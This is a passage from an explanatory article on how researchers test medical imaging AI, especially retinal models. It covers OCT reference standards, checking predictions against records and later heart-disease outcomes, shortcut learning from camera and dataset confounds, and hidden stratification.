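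Researchers in Hong Kong have added the better instrument, OCT, to the screening pathway. In *An AI-Based OCT System to Detect Diabetic Macular Edema*, Zhang, Ran and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 276 people with suspicious photographs either to automatic referral or to an OCT scan that an AI system analysed first. The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 139 people in the automatic group had edema. In the OCT group, ophthalmologists used the AI's reports to select 54 of 137 people for referral, and 41 of those 54 had edema. For ethical reasons, every participant saw a specialist anyway, so the researchers could confirm that none of the other 83 people in the OCT group had edema.

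### What makes OCT a fair judge

OCT can settle a dispute about a photograph because its errors mostly have different causes. It measures depth, so dust on the camera lens or a faint exudate that a grader overlooks does not affect the thickness it records. The two methods can still share errors. A cloudy lens in the patient's eye can spoil both images, and a model trained on one scanner's measurements may learn that scanner's systematic errors. A test on the same scanner would then count those errors as correct answers. The US test is valuable partly because it used a scanner from another manufacturer.

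The scans must also include people whom nobody has flagged, as in Bangkok, where every patient in the data had a scan. The English and Hong Kong tests included only people whose photographs had already raised suspicion. They are good evidence about unnecessary referrals, but they include no one with a swollen retina and a clean photograph, the kind of patient for whom a hidden reading would matter most. Liu and colleagues show one such eye from their other data, with clear edema and no exudates, which the model classified correctly. They don't report how often this happened, and say that larger, planned studies should investigate it.

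Finally, doctors need a reason to trust the instrument that doesn't depend on the model. For OCT, treatment trials provide one. Trials that selected patients by OCT thickness found that injections improved their vision by around 10 to 13 letters on an eye chart, so the measurement identifies people whom treatment can help. But people still have to choose the cut-offs and definitions. NICE, which sets treatment guidance for the NHS, requires a thickness of at least 400 micrometres before treatment starts, far above the limits in these studies. When Liu and colleagues defined edema by fluid within the retina instead of by thickness, the English test set contained 162 cases rather than 37. Across their datasets, only 20% to 66% of the eyes that met either definition met both.

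People still have to read the scans, or check the software that reads them. In the first part of the Hong Kong study, 7.2% of 1,200 scans were ungradable, and the system marked another 49 as uncertain. In Bangkok, the reference standard depended on two doctors finding the centre of the fovea and placing a caliper correctly. But the edges of the retina are visible on a scan, so a third doctor could repeat the measurement to check for mistakes.

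## Checking against known facts and later outcomes

Researchers can check a model's predictions from a retinal photograph by comparing them with a birth date, a blood test or a later hospital record. This lets them test predictions that no scanner can confirm, such as a person's age or whether they will have a heart attack in the next five years. The check works even if nobody knows what the model detects in the photograph.

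### Facts already on file

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues tried to predict facts that doctors did not expect to find in a retinal photograph. They trained networks on photographs from 284,335 people and tested them on 13,025 others. Most photographs came from EyePACS, a US screening service for people with diabetes. The rest came from UK Biobank, a study that follows the health of half a million British adults.

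An average error means little on its own, so the researchers compared the network with a guesser who gives everyone the average value.

| Recorded fact | Network | Guesser |
|---|---|---|
| Age | off by 3.3 years | off by 7.1 years |
| Systolic blood pressure | off by 11.4 mmHg | off by 14.6 mmHg |
| Body mass index | off by 3.3 | off by 3.6 |
| HbA1c (average blood sugar over recent months) | off by 1.39 points | off by 1.67 points |
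| Sex | AUC 0.97 | AUC 0.50 |
| Current smoking | AUC 0.71 | AUC 0.50 |

The network predicted age and sex well, with almost the same results in the British and American test sets. People have since learned to see some of the difference between male and female retinas. The network predicted HbA1c poorly, accounting for only 9% of the variation between patients. Its blood pressure predictions levelled off above about 150 mmHg, so it underestimated the most dangerous pressures.

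When a model's answer matches a record, the match confirms the answer but not how the model reached it. A model can score well by detecting differences in how people with and without a condition were photographed, which is a worry with attempts to diagnose autism from the retina.

### Predicting heart attacks within five years

Poplin and colleagues also trained a network to predict major adverse cardiac events, a category that usually covers heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular disease. Of their data sources, only UK Biobank had recorded these outcomes. Of 11,835 test participants with no earlier event, 105 had one within five years of their retinal photograph.

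The network had an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.72 for SCORE, a standard European risk calculator. With so few events, the difference could easily be due to chance. SCORE may also have been at a disadvantage, since it normally uses cholesterol and UK Biobank's cholesterol results were not yet available.

So the photographs contain information about future heart disease, but a doctor may already have that information. Age alone had an AUC of 0.66, so a network that can estimate age to within about three years can predict heart attacks moderately well without detecting anything else. The doctor can get the patient's age from the file. Age, sex, blood pressure, body mass index and smoking together had an AUC of 0.72. Adding the network raised it to 0.73, and adding the network to SCORE left SCORE's AUC at 0.72.

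### Testing for added value

Suppose two models screen 1,000 people aged 45, of whom 2% will have a heart attack, and 1,000 people aged 65, of whom 10% will. Model A detects only age, and imperfectly, so it flags 90% of the older group and 10% of the younger, regardless of who will have a heart attack. Model B detects damaged vessels and flags half of each group.

| | Model A: risk if flagged | Model A: risk if cleared | Model B: risk if flagged | Model B: risk if cleared |
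|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 9.2% | 2.8% | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Aged 65 | 10% | 10% | 15% | 5% |
| Aged 45 | 2% | 2% | 3% | 1% |

Across all 2,000 people, the models look equally good. But only Model B would give a doctor information beyond the patient's age. Among people of the same age, those Model B flags have three times the risk of those it doesn't, while Model A's flagged and unflagged groups have the same risk.

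Real patients differ in more than age, so researchers usually make this comparison with statistics. They fit one formula that uses age, sex and the routine measurements, then a second that also includes the retinal score. They test both on people whose data they did not use for fitting, to see whether the second ranks patients' risk more accurately or moves the right people across the treatment threshold. The first formula has to be a good one, because if it uses only broad age bands, a retinal score that tracks age within each band will seem to add new information.

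The age that a model estimates from a retina can differ from the person's actual age. Kim, Noh and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of hypertension, diabetes, and smoking on age and sex prediction*, found that all three made a model overestimate people's ages. An overestimate could therefore be a sign of vascular damage, although a doctor can also measure blood pressure and ask about smoking. Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020), in *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*, examined the reverse effect in 3,000 people in Qatar and found that age and sex influence a model's predictions of other risk factors.

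Some evidence suggests that retinal scores add to standard risk measures in people with diabetes. In *Deep-learning prediction of cardiovascular outcomes from routine retinal images*, Syed, Trucco and colleagues (2025) tested a model on screening photographs of 1,241 people with type 2 diabetes in Scotland. Over a median of 9.1 years, 288 of them had a major cardiovascular event. The retinal score and a standard US risk calculator both had an AUC of 0.697, and their scores were strongly correlated (0.66). After the researchers adjusted for the calculator and a genetic risk score, each extra percentage point of retinal risk was still associated with a 3% higher rate of events, so a score ten points higher would mean about a third more risk. Combining all three scores raised the AUC to 0.728, but some of that gain may come from the genetic score.

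### Ten years of records for a cleared product

Mediwhale's newly cleared heart-risk software is Dr Noon CVD, according to Yesil. *Retinal AI risk stratification and cardiovascular event yield across QRISK3 categories* (Thakur, Seo and colleagues, 2026), published three months before the clearance, tested version 1.0.0 of the software on old UK Biobank photographs. Several of the researchers work for Mediwhale.

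The test covered 49,611 people who had no cardiovascular disease and were not taking cholesterol-lowering drugs when the photographs were taken. Hospital and death records showed that 3,472 of them, or 7.0%, had a first cardiovascular event within ten years. The rate was 2.7% among people the software had rated low risk, 5.7% among those rated moderate risk and 11.2% among those rated high risk.

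The researchers compared the software with QRISK3, the calculator that British doctors use to decide whether to offer a statin. They scored both with the C-index, which is similar to the AUC but takes timing into account. It is the share of comparable pairs in which the person who had the event sooner also had the higher score. The software scored 0.64 and QRISK3 0.65, so the photograph was about as informative as the questionnaire and blood test.

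The software's added value over QRISK3 looks small. Within each of three QRISK3 bands, the event rate was 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points higher among people with a high retinal score than among the others. But the bands are wide enough to group someone with a QRISK3 of 1% with someone at 7%, so part of the gap may reflect differences that QRISK3 had already measured. The software also flagged 8,215 people whose QRISK3 was below 10%, the British threshold for offering a statin. Their event rate was 7.7%, still below the threshold.

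An earlier UK Biobank study was more encouraging. It found that people with a borderline QRISK3 and a high retinal score had an actual risk above 10%, according to *Clinical Positioning and Implementation of a Deep-Learning Retinal Biomarker (Reti-CVD)* (Rho, Kang and colleagues, 2026). Thakur and colleagues put the figure for that group at 9.8%. Rho and colleagues say that the earlier study optimised its risk cut-offs on UK Biobank, which can make results look better than they are. Thakur and colleagues say that they took their cut-offs from a Korean study and did not use UK Biobank to choose them.

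Another weakness of Mediwhale's software is that its developers trained it to predict coronary artery calcium, as measured by CT scans, not heart attacks. Rho and colleagues point out that errors can enter twice, first in estimating calcium from the retinal photograph and then in inferring heart attack risk from calcium. They found no trial showing that patients do better when doctors use the score.

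### Prospective studies of heart and kidney disease

A prospective study enrols people and takes the photographs according to a plan, instead of using existing data. The CLAiR trial, a prospective study, recruited 874 people. The American College of Cardiology's *With Help from AI, Eye Images Offer Window into Cardiovascular Risk* (2026) reports a sensitivity of 91.1% and a specificity of 86.2%. But the reference standard was a risk calculator, which depends heavily on age.

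Torres-Macho, Sánchez-Uriz and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of an artificial intelligence-based tool to detect subclinical atheroesclerosis*, used a better reference standard. At a hospital in Madrid, they photographed the retinas of 931 people without known cardiovascular disease. On the same day, staff used ultrasound to check each person's neck and groin for plaque, the fatty deposits that narrow arteries. About half had plaque. This is probably the most direct prospective test from 2025 or 2026 of whether retinal images can be used to detect heart and artery disease, although it took place at one hospital and many participants were health workers or their relatives.

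The researchers set aside 150 people for the final test and fixed the cut-off beforehand. Using photographs alone, the model had an AUC of 0.80. It flagged 67 of the 76 people with plaque, but also 32 of the 74 without plaque. All nine people it missed had plaque in only one or two of the four arteries examined.

Age could explain much of this. In the full study, people with plaque averaged 56.9 years old, and those without averaged 48.1. If ages in both groups follow a bell curve, the reported averages and spreads imply an AUC of about 0.76 for age alone, which is within the margin of error of the model's 0.80. The model also did worse at separating people of similar ages, with an AUC of 0.74 at ages 46–55 and 0.65 at ages 56–65. Its AUC was 0.85 among people aged 45 or younger, but only seven of them had plaque.

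For kidney disease, results are better for detection than for prediction. The review *Applications of Machine Learning for Early Diagnosis and Prognosis* describes models that detected existing chronic kidney disease from photographs with AUCs of 0.885 and 0.870. One group's model, which also used clinical data, predicted who would later develop the disease with a C-index of 0.719.

### Predicting retinopathy before it appears

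Retinopathy is a convenient outcome to predict because screening programmes already look for it at regular intervals. Graders can therefore check a prediction by looking for signs of retinopathy in a later photograph, even though nobody could check it when it was made.

Dai, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *A deep learning system for predicting time to progression of diabetic retinopathy*, built DeepDR Plus, which estimates when a person's retinopathy will get worse over the next five years. They first trained it on 717,308 photographs to recognise features of the disease, then on photographs from 17,190 people whose later grades they knew. On 1,910 other people, it had a C-index of 0.823 using the photograph alone, while a model using only clinical data had 0.696. Combining the two gave 0.833, so the photograph clearly added information to the routine measurements.

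A grader might also expect an eye with mild damage to get worse sooner than a healthy one, so the researchers looked separately at people with no retinopathy at the start. The C-index was almost unchanged, at 0.826. The system must have detected something that the graders had not recorded. This could be a subtle change in the vessels or tiny lesions that the graders had missed, since graders often miss microaneurysms.

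The external validation is unusually broad, covering eight other groups of patients from China and Singapore. The C-index in these groups ranged from 0.786 to 0.802. The share of eyes that got worse ranged from 2% to 17%, so some of these tests relied on few cases, with only 25 eyes getting worse in one group.

Dai and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if 2,185 people in a Chinese community study had followed the system's advice on when to return. The average gap between screenings would have grown from 12 months to 32. The programme would have detected worsening late in 1.05% of people and sight-threatening disease late in 0.18%. These numbers come from existing records, and no clinic had used the system to schedule appointments.

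### Why later outcomes can mislead

A ten-year forecast takes ten years to check, and by then the developers may have replaced the model and clinics may have bought new cameras. Researchers avoid the wait by running a new model on old photographs, as Thakur and colleagues did, but this limits them to the people who joined the old study. UK Biobank's volunteers, for example, are healthier than the general population, so they have fewer events.

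Some patients also do not return for follow-up. Suppose a model flags 200 people and 40 of them (20%) get worse. If only 20 of those 40 return for another photograph, along with 144 of the other 160, the records will show 20 cases among 164 people, or about 12%. Dai and colleagues could not detect such losses in an Indian group they analysed, because they included only eyes with gradable photographs at both the first and the last visit. Linking to hospital and death records, as UK Biobank does, helps with heart attacks but not with conditions that are found only when someone checks for them.

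The model can influence how often patients are examined. If a clinic followed DeepDR Plus, it would photograph high-risk patients every year and some low-risk patients only after five years. It would find new disease sooner in the high-risk group because it looked more often, and the records would make the model seem more accurate than it was. To avoid this, the clinic would have to examine at least a random sample of low-risk patients on the same schedule as high-risk patients.

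Treatment can make a correct warning look like a false alarm by preventing the predicted harm. In Dai and colleagues' Chinese community study, some people were in a programme of regular check-ups, specialist advice and help with their lifestyle. Among eyes that the system had rated as high risk, 13.3% got worse in the programme and 16.6% outside it. Among low-risk eyes, the rate was about 2.5% in both groups. If the programme caused the difference, some of the system's apparent false alarms were correct warnings that doctors had acted on. However, people were not assigned to the programme at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

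Treatment can also distort a comparison between two scores. British doctors use QRISK3 when deciding whether to offer statins, but nobody was using retinal scores to treat UK Biobank's participants. Statins would have prevented some of the events that QRISK3 predicted, which could have made QRISK3 look less accurate compared with the retinal software. In the Scottish study, the US calculator forecast an average ten-year risk of 35%, but only 23% of people had an event during follow-up. Preventive treatment, shorter follow-up for some patients and the use of an American formula on Scottish patients may each explain part of that gap.

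### The average and the individual

Of the 18,321 people whom Mediwhale's software rated as high risk, 2,057 had an event within ten years and 16,264 did not. One person's outcome can't show whether the software estimated that person's risk correctly, so outcomes can only test its estimates across a group.

The main test is calibration, which compares predicted risks with actual event rates. Thakur and colleagues did not carry out a formal calibration, and Rho and colleagues found that studies of the software rarely report one. Good calibration is also not enough, because a model that gave every UK Biobank participant a risk of 7.0% would be perfectly calibrated on average but would not show who was at higher risk.

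A patient also belongs to many groups. The event rate was 11.2% among people with a high retinal score, 7.7% among those who also had a QRISK3 below 10%, and 25.6% among those who also had diabetes. All three figures are correct, but a doctor who knew only the retinal score would quote 11.2% to all of these patients. More information about the patient gives a more relevant rate, but that rate is still an average for a group.

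A second measurement can settle a claim about a patient's present condition. If the Madrid model flags a patient, an ultrasound on the same day can show whether there is plaque. In about a third of flagged patients, there was none. A clinic could therefore use the photograph to decide who needs an ultrasound, without trusting the model's answer about any one patient. With a ten-year forecast, the doctor has to decide on treatment before any such check is possible.

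## Testing whether the model uses the wrong signal

A model's answers may match the medical record only because people with and without a condition were photographed with different cameras. Such a difference is a shortcut, meaning it predicts the label in the collected data but has no dependable link to the condition.

Training does not discourage shortcuts, because it reinforces any feature that reduces errors on the labelled photographs. A camera's colour balance affects the whole image, so a network may learn it more easily than a faint change in a few vessels.

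### How a shortcut produces a high score

Suppose researchers have photographs of 500 people with a condition, all from camera A. They also have photographs of 500 people without it, 450 from camera B and 50 from camera A. A model that detects only the camera flags everyone photographed with camera A. It finds all 500 cases and wrongly flags 50 of the 500 others, so its sensitivity is 100%, its specificity 90% and its AUC 0.95. Testing the model on photographs held out from this set wouldn't expose the problem, because camera and condition are correlated in those photographs too. In a clinic that owns only camera A, the model would flag every patient, and its AUC would be 0.5.

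When a disease is visible, people may notice that a model is using the wrong signal. *ShortKit-ML*, a 2026 toolkit for finding shortcuts in medical images, lists chest drains, rulers and left and right markers among the shortcuts that earlier models relied on. A doctor can see these objects and knows that they are not the disease. But when nobody can see the correct signal, a photograph that the model flagged because of the camera looks as normal as one it flagged because of a hidden change in the retina.

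### A perfect score for autism

Doctors diagnose autism from behaviour and development, so an eye specialist cannot check a diagnosis that a model makes from the retina. In *Development of Deep Ensembles to Screen for Autism and Symptom Severity*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2023) trained networks to make that diagnosis using retinal photographs of 958 children and adolescents at Severance Hospital in Seoul, half of them autistic and half with typical development. They matched the groups by age and sex, so both had an average age of 7.8 years and were 82% male.

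The networks had an AUC, a sensitivity and a specificity of 1.00 on participants whose photographs were not used in training. The result was the same when the researchers included only four-year-olds. The study cites lower sensitivities for existing screening methods, 83% for a widely used questionnaire based on parents' reports and 96% for structured observation by trained professionals.

Heatmaps highlighted the optic disc. The researchers then blacked out each photograph in steps of 5%, starting with the least important parts according to the heatmaps. The AUC was still 1.00 when only the tenth of the image containing the optic disc remained.

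Kim and colleagues think the networks detected a real difference in the eye. The retina develops from the same tissue as the brain, and earlier studies had found a thinner layer of nerve fibres in the retinas of autistic people. The layer's thickness is related to the size of the optic disc, so the disc is a plausible place to find a sign of autism. Researchers have also found abnormal retinas in mice with mutations in genes linked to autism.

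The researchers collected the two groups' photographs differently, which suggests another explanation. The hospital's child psychiatry department recruited the autistic participants between April and October 2022. The other participants' photographs came from the ophthalmology department's records and dated from December 2007 to February 2023. Cameras, settings, software and staff can all change over 15 years, and a child who joins a study may have a different kind of appointment from a child who visits an eye clinic.

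At least one difference was visible, since most of the control photographs had panels along the edge giving the person's age, sex and examination date. The researchers removed the panels by cutting off the top and bottom tenth of every image. But the panels suggest that the two sets of images had gone through different software, which could have left differences in colour, sharpness or compression in the rest of the photograph, including the optic disc. The blackout test therefore can't separate the two explanations, because under either one a small piece of the image could be enough for the model to tell the two groups apart.

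The results for symptom severity fit the second explanation, though they don't prove it. The networks had to separate autistic participants with severe symptoms from those with milder ones, all recruited by the same department in the same seven months. The AUC was 0.74 when professionals had assessed severity and 0.44, no better than guessing, when the measure was a questionnaire that caregivers usually complete. Kim and colleagues suggest that the professionals' assessments were more accurate. The weaker results could also arise because a clue that separated the two sets of photographs would not help within one of them. But severity may be harder to detect, and the researchers had far fewer photographs for this task.

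A score of 1.00 is a reason for caution. A thinner nerve fibre layer is an average difference between groups, and groups that differ on average usually still overlap a lot. Doctors also misdiagnose some people, so even a model that read the retina perfectly should disagree with some of their diagnoses.

The researchers also report that the networks were very confident about the test photographs and much less confident about 962 photographs of other eye diseases from a public dataset. They take this as evidence that the networks can detect their own uncertainty. However, the public photographs did not come from the hospital, so a network that had learned to recognise the hospital's two sources would probably be uncertain about them too.

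The study lists its use of a single hospital as a limitation, though the researchers also present this as a way to control for differences in photography. The list does not mention the difference in dates. None of this proves that the networks used a shortcut. A better test would be to photograph new autistic and non-autistic children in the same clinic during the same weeks, with one camera and an operator who does not know the diagnoses. An earlier Hong Kong study, *A machine learning approach for retinal images analysis* (Lai, Lee and colleagues, 2020), reported a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 91%, but it was too small to settle the question.

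### A demonstrated shortcut in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, many researchers announced systems that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used methods for explaining a network's output to find out what such systems had learned. They found that the systems relied on confounding factors, meaning differences between the positive and negative X-rays other than the disease. The systems looked accurate but failed on X-rays from new hospitals. Together, these findings are much stronger evidence than exists for the autism study.

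DeGrave and colleagues describe the usual way of collecting the training data as "a nearly ideal scenario" for learning shortcuts. If positive X-rays come from one collection and negative ones from another, for example, the model can use any difference between the collections as a clue to the diagnosis.

They also warn that external validation is not enough. A drop in accuracy at a new hospital is a sign of trouble, but accuracy can also hold up because the same shortcut works there. If both hospitals use a portable machine for their sickest patients, a model that detects which machine took the image will do well at both.

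### Predicting the label without the retina

Researchers can start with an easy test that doesn't require the model. They set the images aside and try to predict the diagnosis only from facts about how each one was taken, such as the site, camera, date and file size. If they succeed, the data contain a shortcut that a network could learn. In the autism study, the date alone would correctly identify every control photographed before April 2022.

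Alutaibi and Alazmi ran this test on their own work after comparing five networks. They had pooled 11,223 photographs from three public datasets to cover six eye conditions and healthy eyes. Nearly all the photographs with diabetic retinopathy were 1,024 pixels wide, and nearly all the others were 512. Labeling every 1,024-pixel image as diabetic retinopathy, and no others, was correct for 11,221 of the 11,223 photographs. All five networks had detected every case of diabetic retinopathy, and this result now suggested that they might have relied on image size. The heatmaps had not aroused suspicion, because some of them highlighted exudates and abnormal new vessels, where a doctor would look.

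The researchers had resized the images first, so the networks couldn't read the width from the file. To find out whether other traces remained, the researchers gave every image the same dimensions and reduced each one to 22 numbers, such as its average colour and the share of pixels that were not black. None of these described the anatomy of the eye. A simple classifier then used the numbers to identify each image's source dataset and condition. Its balanced accuracy, which gives each category equal weight however many images it has, was 97% for the dataset (guessing would give 33%) and 38% for the condition (guessing would give 14%).

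The researchers withdrew their original conclusion about which network was best and rebuilt the study from one of the three datasets. The average of nine networks had an AUC of 0.930 across the seven categories, and 0.978 on an outside dataset that contained only four of them. The 22 numbers still predicted the condition 8 percentage points better than chance. This was within the 15-point limit the researchers had set, but they could not explain it. Some of this advantage may reflect the disease itself, because a cataract can cloud the whole photograph.

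*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a more targeted version of the test for COVID-19 X-rays. A "shortcut detective" is a classifier for one specific feature, such as sharpness. If it can separate the positive X-rays in a dataset from the negative ones, that feature is a possible shortcut. The test found that sharpness and contrast were shortcuts in one widely used public dataset, but not in three others that medical professionals had curated.

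These tests show which shortcuts are available to a model, but not which ones it uses. They also cover only features that someone recorded or thought to measure. If a clinic replaced a lens without noting it, a clean result would not show whether the new lens had created a shortcut.

### Matching the groups and reversing the link

If researchers suspect that a model is detecting the camera, they can compare people with and without the condition who were photographed with the same camera. In the example with cameras A and B, they would keep the 50 controls from camera A and select 50 cases from the same camera. The AUC of a model that detects only the camera would drop from 0.95 to 0.5, while a model that detects the condition would keep most of its score. Matching on age and sex, as in the autism study, does not remove a difference between cameras.

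Matching can discard much of the data. The example uses only 100 of the 1,000 photographs, and matching would be impossible if no control had been photographed with camera A. It is better to collect data in a way that avoids the need for matching. In the Bangkok study of macular edema, people with and without swelling had all come to the same retina clinic, so the way the clinic took photographs revealed much less about who had swelling.

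A harsher test reverses the link between the shortcut and the condition. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) applies this test to OCT scans and chest X-rays. The OCT task was to detect drusen, deposits that form under the retina. The researchers added an artificial distortion to some scans so that its presence or absence matched the diagnosis in 95% of the training data. The X-ray task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the shortcut was the patient's sex.

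They then tested each network on ordinary images and on images in which the link was reversed. The table shows the average AUC of a standard network and two remedies.

| Method | OCT, ordinary | OCT, reversed | X-ray, ordinary | X-ray, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Rebalancing | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Rebalancing and separation | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

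The standard network was nearly perfect on the ordinary OCT scans, which had no distortion. A hospital that tested it only on scans like these would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

Rebalancing means showing the network rare combinations more often, such as scans with drusen but no distortion. Separation divides the network's internal representation into two parts, one for the condition and one for the suspected shortcut, and training penalises the network when the two parts share information. The most reliable combination of methods based this penalty on distance correlation, a measure of dependence that is zero only when two quantities are unrelated.

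Both remedies work only if the researchers know what the shortcut is and have at least a few counterexamples. Here, 5% of the training images went against the pattern. If every case came from one camera and every control from another, the researchers would have no counterexamples to show the network.

### Covering parts of the photograph

Another test is to mask the part of the image where the disease should appear. If the model scores just as well, it may be using something else. Researchers can also keep only that part, as Varadarajan and colleagues did when they showed that the information about edema was concentrated around the fovea.

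Tests that mask part of an image can be hard to interpret. Doctors look for signs of glaucoma mainly in the optic disc. The review *Augmented Decisions* reports that one network detected glaucoma with an AUC of 0.94 on complete photographs and about 0.88 with the disc fully masked. It concludes that the network used signs in the surrounding retina. This is plausible, because glaucoma also damages the nerve fibres there. But the network could also have used a trace left by the camera, which masking the disc would not remove.

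Covering the optic disc would be a useful test of the autism networks, because the biological explanation predicts a large drop in performance. The original test instead covered everything except the disc. It also used each photograph's own heatmap to choose which pixels to black out, so the shape and position of the remaining patch could have differed between the groups, and a network might learn something from the outline alone. Using the same mask for every photograph would avoid this.

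Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features*, altered photographs to see what RETFound responds to. RETFound is a large model pre-trained on about 1.6 million retinal images, which other researchers adapt to their own tasks. Here the task was to sort photographs from a public dataset into healthy eyes, diabetic retinopathy and glaucoma. The circle of visible retina was slightly larger in the photographs of healthy eyes, with a radius of about 990 to 996 pixels compared with 975 to 985 in the others. The researchers think the difference probably came from how people took or processed the images, not from anatomy.

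When the researchers cropped every photograph to the area that all of them shared, RETFound's accuracy fell from 92.7% to 80.6%, while three general-purpose networks lost between 6 and 7 percentage points. They then standardised the colour, contrast and brightness of everything except the vessels and the optic disc. RETFound's accuracy fell to 68.2%, about the same as when they replaced those areas with a single constant value. But when they used software to find and paint over lesions outside the vessels, accuracy fell only from 80.6% to 80.3%.

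This pattern is worrying in a model meant to detect disease, but Li and colleagues don't claim to have isolated a shortcut. The background contains real signs of disease as well as traces of the camera, and the software may have missed some lesions. Accuracy fell a long way but stayed above chance, so the vessels and optic disc must have carried some information too.

### Changing the camera

Researchers can also train a model on photographs from one camera and test it on photographs from another. Tang (2026) did this in *From Canon to Nikon*, using a Brazilian dataset of 8,524 patients from three outpatient centres. Tang used a smaller relative of RETFound to turn each photograph into a set of features, then trained simple classifiers on the features from the Canon photographs. The table gives the AUC for five of the 12 tasks.

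| Finding | Canon | Nikon |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy | 0.940 | 0.946 |
| Macular edema | 0.952 | 0.952 |
| Age-related macular degeneration | 0.976 | 0.909 |
| Hypertensive retinopathy | 0.864 | 0.690 |
| Haemorrhage | 0.804 | 0.569 |

A good result for diabetic retinopathy is therefore weak evidence of how well the same features will work for another condition. Sharper images and different classifiers did not reliably close the gaps. The haemorrhage figures are imprecise and their confidence intervals overlap, but the drop for hypertensive retinopathy is well outside the margin of error.

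The two cameras photographed different patients, and the Nikon images were worse. Specialists had judged 18.6% of them inadequate, compared with 8.8% of the Canon images, mostly because they did not show the right area of the retina. Tang says the data can't separate the effect of the camera from the effect of image quality.

The experiment also doesn't directly test for a shortcut. All the training photographs came from a Canon camera, so the classifiers could not have learned to use the difference between the two cameras. They may have learned a real sign of disease that looks different in Nikon photographs, or something about the Canon clinics that the Nikon clinics did not share. A stable score doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because the same shortcut could exist in both sets of photographs.

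*FOCUS* (Restrepo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared models across ten public datasets and found that general-purpose image models mostly ranked patients better than models pre-trained on retinal images. The gap was widest, at 0.162 in average AUC, on the only dataset of mobile phone photographs. Pre-training on retinal images may tie a model too closely to conventional cameras, but the phone dataset also had different patients and labels, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the camera.

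To isolate the camera's effect, researchers would have to photograph the same people with both cameras. They would photograph each person with cameras A and B on the same day, in random order, and then use one of the cameras again. The person's health would not have changed, so the repeat would show how much the model's answer varies from one photograph to the next. If the answer changed for 4 people in 100 between photographs from the same camera, but for 30 in 100 between cameras, the camera would be affecting the result.

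Even this test would miss a shortcut based on the child's behaviour, which can affect photographs from both cameras. An autistic child who finds it hard to sit still might produce blurred or off-centre photographs on any machine. A model that detected the blur could be fairly accurate in that clinic, but the claim that it detected autism from the retina would be false. The model would also flag children who fidgeted for other reasons.

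### Varying what the model encodes

Developers can try to remove a suspected shortcut from the images, but they can't tell by looking whether they have succeeded. In 2023 Coyner and colleagues showed that networks could identify a person's race from maps of the retinal vessels, which look to a human like little more than a pattern of lines. If race is linked to the diagnosis in the training data, perhaps because two clinics serve different communities, a network could still use race even after the colour is removed from the images.

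The presence of such information doesn't show that a model relies on it. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) developed a test for this in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They began with networks that detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays and suspected that the networks were using the patient's age. Age is a difficult case because many diseases are more common in older people, so it can be a legitimate clue.

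Each network had two outputs, one for the condition and one for age, which shared the same internal layers. During training, the researchers could increase the influence of the age output so that the shared layers stored more information about age, or make it negative so that they stored less. They trained five networks at each of 25 settings, for a total of 125.

To measure how much information about age each network had stored, the researchers froze its shared layers and trained a new output to predict age from them. For ordinary networks, whose original training included no age labels, the predictions were off by 11.9 years on average. Guessing the average age for everyone gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network built to predict age gave 6.4.

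Finally, they checked whether the networks that stored more about age also had more unequal error rates across age groups. If the two rise together, the networks are probably using age as a shortcut. They tested the method on data in which they had deliberately strengthened or removed the link between age and the condition.

| Training data | Age gap between people with and without the condition | Correlation between stored age and unequal errors |
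|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.22 |
| Link strengthened | 11.2 years | 0.67 |
| Link removed | close to zero | not significant |

The method detected a weak shortcut in the original data and a strong one where the researchers had planted it. Measuring only the stored information would have been misleading. Among networks that could predict age about equally well (to within 8.5 to 9.5 years), performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age when the link was absent and 47% when it was strong.

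The researchers also found a shortcut involving race in networks that detect an enlarged heart. Some of the altered networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate. A model for skin conditions was much less likely to detect acne in older patients, but a shortcut probably wasn't the cause, because changing the amount of age information the model stored had no consistent effect on the unequal errors. A shortcut had seemed likely because the model stored a lot of information about age and people with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others.

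The same method could test whether a retinal model uses the camera or the year of the photograph, if someone recorded them. Records are often missing. According to *Machine learning derived retinal pigment score from ophthalmic imaging*, fewer than 20% of public retinal datasets include patient characteristics such as age, sex or ethnicity. The method also requires retraining the network many times, so a hospital that has bought a finished product can't run the test without the developer's help.

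## Finding failures hidden by good averages

A model that detects a real sign of disease in most patients can still fail badly on a small group. Suppose 1,000 people have a disease, 950 in a common form and 50 in a dangerous form. A model detects 95% of the common cases but only 40% of the dangerous ones.

| Form of disease | People | Detected | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 950 | 903 | 47 | 95% |
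| Dangerous | 50 | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| Total | 1,000 | 923 | 77 | 92% |

The model's overall sensitivity of 92% hides how often it misses the dangerous form, which accounts for 5% of the cases and 39% of the misses. Even if the model missed all 50 people with that form, its overall sensitivity would still be 90%.

Hidden stratification occurs when a good average conceals poor performance on an unlabelled subgroup. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) point out that one medical label usually covers several conditions. "Lung cancer", for example, includes solid and fainter tumours, in the centre of the lung or at its edge. Serious forms of a disease also tend to be rarer than mild ones, so they have less influence on the average.

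### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

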